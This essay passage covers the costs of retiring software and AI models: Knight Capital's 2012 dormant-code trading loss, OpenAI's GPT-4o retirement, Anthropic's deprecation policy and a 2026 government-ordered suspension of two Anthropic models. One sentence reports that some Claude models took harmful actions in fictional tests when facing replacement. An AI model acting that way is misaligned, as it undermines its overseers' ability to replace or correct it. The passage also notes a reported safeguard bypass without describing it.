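These tasks limit the total saving. Suppose that writing changes takes 40 percent of the extra staff's time in the break-even example, and that agents do it at no cost. The staff cost would fall to $600,000, and the clever system would stay cheaper for about 4.6 years. For it to stay cheaper for 7.2 years, agents would also have to take over more than half of the deciding, reviewing and testing.

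A simple system therefore keeps some of its advantage, because it has fewer parts to test and less behaviour for its owners to approve. The advantage is probably smallest for programs like Stockfish and SAT solvers, where developers can check most changes automatically. It is larger for translation systems, whose output people still have to judge.

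## Switching systems off: Knight Capital, GPT-4o and the withdrawals of June 2026

A company can also end the upkeep of a system by switching it off, but this has three drawbacks. Somebody has to find and remove everything that depends on the system, such as other programs and old settings. People who relied on it lose something, even if they get a replacement. If the company keeps the old system available to spare them that loss, it has to keep paying for it.

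### Knight Capital's unused code

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost control of its trading software for 45 minutes, which cost it more than $460 million. The software was hand-written code that did not learn from data. The fault was in a function that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, investigated and described what went wrong in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight's router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. A function called Power Peg counted the shares traded so far and stopped when the customer's order was full. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router sent child orders for 100 at a time, the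 count reached 1,000 after ten had gone through, and the router stopped.

The fault developed in four steps:

- In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
- In 2005 programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code. Nobody tested Power Peg again, so nobody noticed that it could no longer tell when an order was full.
- In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, meaning to delete Power Peg at the same time. The programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg, to switch on the new code.
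- From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

When trading began on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the reused flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it had no working counter. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

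Knight could have caught the problem sooner. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but they did not usually read these messages. Knight also kept unmatched trades in an account with a $2 million limit, but had not linked the limit to anything that would stop trading.

While the router was still sending orders, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Undoing a recent update is often a sensible first response to a fault, but these servers also still had Power Peg on them, so the flag now switched it on there and the losses grew.

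Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The trading losses had already pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013).

Knight could have deleted Power Peg in 2003 and nobody would have missed it. The difficulty was its connections to the rest of the router through the counter and the flag. These connections, like a model's undeclared consumers, were easy to overlook, but finding them need not have taken much work. The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the disaster, and that a test in 2005 could have exposed the broken counter.

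If one programmer earning $100,000 a year had taken a month to delete and test the code, it would have cost about $8,300. That would have been worth paying to avoid even a 1 in 55,000 chance of a $460 million loss. But a large company may have thousands of unused functions, and removing each one carries some risk. Knight's disaster began while it was trying to replace old code, whereas Stockfish's developers played 300,000 test games before deleting their old evaluation.

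### GPT-4o's two removals

Users can lose a model they value even when its removal works as planned, as OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o shows. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored the older model for paying subscribers after they protested. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), some people had become attached to the model, which was known for its eagerness to please.

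| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI launches GPT-5, removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restores it for paying subscribers |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces the final removal |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT, with a temporary exception for organisations |
| 3 April 2026 | The exception ends |

OpenAI (2026) explained both decisions in its January announcement. Some subscribers had asked for more time to move work such as developing creative ideas, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. OpenAI then changed the personality of its newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT was. By January it considered these changes sufficient, and only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It wanted to concentrate on the models most people used.

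That percentage still means 100,000 people a day for every 100 million users. It may also understate GPT-4o's popularity among those who could choose it. If OpenAI counted all users and only 5 percent of them paid, about 2 percent of subscribers were choosing GPT-4o each day. The percentage also doesn't measure how much each of them lost, and the announcement gives no other indication of this, such as how many people cancelled their subscriptions after the first removal.

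These users valued the way GPT-4o talked to them, so they lost something even though its replacement was more capable. OpenAI then removed that replacement, GPT-5.1, from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than four weeks after removing GPT-4o, so anyone who had moved to it had to move again.

OpenAI was more cautious with organisations. The February removal did not affect developers whose programs used GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface (API). Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o for another seven weeks in Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT they had set up for particular tasks. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a similar option for organisations whose work depends on other older models. Individual subscribers got 15 days' notice of the final removal, but they had already had about six months to adapt.

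### The cost of keeping old models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic explained why developers do not keep every model running. The cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available, it wrote, "scales roughly linearly with the number of models we serve", so twice as many models cost about twice as much.

Part of the reason is probably that a model has to stay loaded on chips to answer quickly, however few people use it. In an invented example, one copy of an old model fills eight H100 chips. At the September 2026 rent of $3.28 an hour for each chip, keeping it loaded costs about $230,000 a year. That is less than a tenth of a cent per request if the model gets a million requests a day, but 63 cents if it gets 1,000.

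In December 2026 Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page listed 18 model versions in service and 20 it had retired. If every version cost the same to keep available, running all 38 would cost roughly twice as much as running the 18. Anthropic has not given a dollar figure, so outsiders cannot compare the added cost with what users lose when a model is retired.

Saving a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, is much cheaper than running the model. Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly within the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It called this a "small and low-cost first step" that would let it bring old models back. But running an old model still requires compatible software and chips, which may become hard to find, as happened with the old SAT solver BerkMin.

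Anthropic also listed reasons to avoid retiring models. Once a model is retired, researchers can no longer compare it with newer ones. In tests using fictional scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Anthropic's most speculative concern was that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. Paid subscribers can still use the model, and developers can ask for access. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company chose it partly because many users and researchers were fond of it. Anthropic did not promise the same for later models, because the cost still grows with each one.

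For ordinary retirements, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice and emails customers who use the model through its own API. Customers can download a record showing which of their access keys still use an old model. This makes those customers easy to find, but not the people who rely on their products.

Customers still have to test a replacement and sometimes change their code. For example, models from version 4.7 onward return an error if a program changes their "temperature", a setting that controls how random the answers are. Sonnet 4.5, dated 29 September 2025, stayed in service for 14 months, so customers may have to do this work about once a year.

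### The withdrawals of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic's customers lost access without notice to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Washington time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order used export controls to bar foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. According to Fortune (2026), it covered Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

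The government was concerned about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disagreed that this justified a withdrawal, because it found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

Willison (2026) had a script send Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute that evening. The script got its last answer just before 9:58 pm and an error at 9:59, a little over four and a half hours after Anthropic received the order. The error message included an instruction to switch to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model.

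The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July with a new safety filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocked the reported bypass in over 99 percent of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming, and the system sent these to Opus 4.8 instead.

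Subscribers also lost most of an introductory offer. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had included Fable 5 in subscription plans at no extra cost until 22 June. After the model returned, subscribers could use it for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, and then had to pay for it separately.

By coincidence, Anthropic retired Opus 4 that same week, on 15 June, after 62 days' notice. Comparing the problems customers had in the two cases could show how much notice helps, but neither Anthropic nor the outside analysts covering the withdrawal published such a comparison.

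### What customers lost and what they used instead

Analysts at two technology advisory firms expected the immediate damage to be small. Forrester's *Total Recall* and Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* both point out that the models had been available for only three days. Forrester thought that most large companies had done little to build them into products yet. These are informed judgements made soon after the event, and neither firm reports surveying affected customers.

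Some data on switching comes from OpenRouter, which gives customers access to models from many companies. *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* (2026) measured the text that customers sent to each company's models. The table includes GLM, a family of models from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Anthropic's token counts are calculated from its share of the rounded totals.

| Week in June | Total tokens | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's tokens | GLM's share |
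|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 trillion | 19.1% | 4.6 trillion | 0% |
| 9–15 | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 6.0 trillion | 0% |
| 16–22 | 32 trillion | 17.7% | 5.7 trillion | 4.7% |
| 23–29 | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 5.6 trillion | 6.7% |

According to the article, GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost. But Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on 16 June, at a tenth of Fable 5's price, and would probably have gained customers anyway. The weekly figures also seem to leave out Z.ai's older model, GLM-5.1. With the article's daily figures for that model added, GLM's share was about 2 percent in the first week and 7 percent in the last.

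Anthropic's own traffic in the last week of June was still more than 20 percent higher than in the week before Fable 5's release. The figures don't measure how many customers followed the error message's advice, because moving from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 leaves Anthropic's share unchanged. OpenRouter makes switching easy, so its customers may have been less dependent on one company than most.

The withdrawal was the main reason Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, according to the Financial Times article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026). Growth then recovered, and annualised revenue reached $65 billion in July, up from $47 billion in May. The article gives no figure for June, so the size of the slowdown is unclear.

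Many customers also managed without Fable 5 after it came back. Hammond cites data from the payments firm Ramp showing that, more than two months after its release, Fable 5 accounted for only about 11 percent of 70,000 companies' spending on Anthropic's tools. Opus 4.8 had 28 percent in July, according to Ramp figures that Willison quotes. Analysts and investors mainly attributed Fable 5's low share to its high price and the ability of older models to do most business work. Some customers may also have stayed with whatever they adopted in June, but these totals cannot show whether they did.

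These figures measure text and spending, not how many programs failed, how long repairs took or how much worse the replacement's answers were. The missing evidence matters most for the cybersecurity partners using Mythos 5, who lost access to the model for at least two weeks. A general-purpose substitute may not have been able to do the same work.

### Complexity or dependence

The June withdrawal suggests that how hard a system is to switch off depends mainly on how much other people and programs rely on it, rather than on how sophisticated it is. Fable 5 was more advanced than any model Anthropic had previously offered the public, and the company shut it down in an evening.

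The Pentagon had much more trouble giving up earlier Claude models. Capacity (2026) reports that Claude was the first AI model approved for classified US networks and that the military had already made it part of its work. In March 2026, after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the government gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, according to Fortune (2026).

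Replacing the model itself was the easier part. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to the defence contractor Palantir as saying that "it's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". Air Force Times reports that certifying the changed systems could take months and that some users were delaying the move. Capacity cites Pentagon users who expected it to take up to 18 months.

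Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. At that pace the whole move would take about five months. But the remaining third may be the hardest, and the department was in a public feud with Anthropic, which gave it a reason to emphasise its progress. Classified networks also have unusually strict approval rules, but a much simpler program in Claude's place would have needed certification too. This supports the view that the department's dependence on Claude explains how long the move takes.

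Suppose a model gains 100 dependent programs a day and each needs a week of work to move to another model. Moving them all would take 300 weeks of work if the model were withdrawn after three days and 36,500 if it were withdrawn after a year, even though the model is no more complicated than before. The actual work would vary, since some programs can change models with one line of code and others need months of testing.

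Knight Capital's loss fits this explanation less neatly. Power Peg was a simple function that nobody used, yet leaving it in place proved disastrous. Other parts of the router had hidden connections to it, and such connections become more likely as a program gains parts. This kind of complexity makes a system harder to remove, but it lies in the surrounding code. A very clever algorithm with one clear connection to the rest of a program could be much easier to remove.

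Users can also become more dependent on a sophisticated model, because if no other model can do the same work, they have nothing to switch to. Gartner warned that the work might then return to people instead of moving to a weaker model. A larger model also tends to need more chips, so it costs more to keep available for the people who still want it.

Forrester advises companies to list every workflow that relies on a single model and to test a substitute before they need it. This reduces the cost of a sudden shutdown but adds upkeep, because companies then have to test their software on new versions of two models instead of one.
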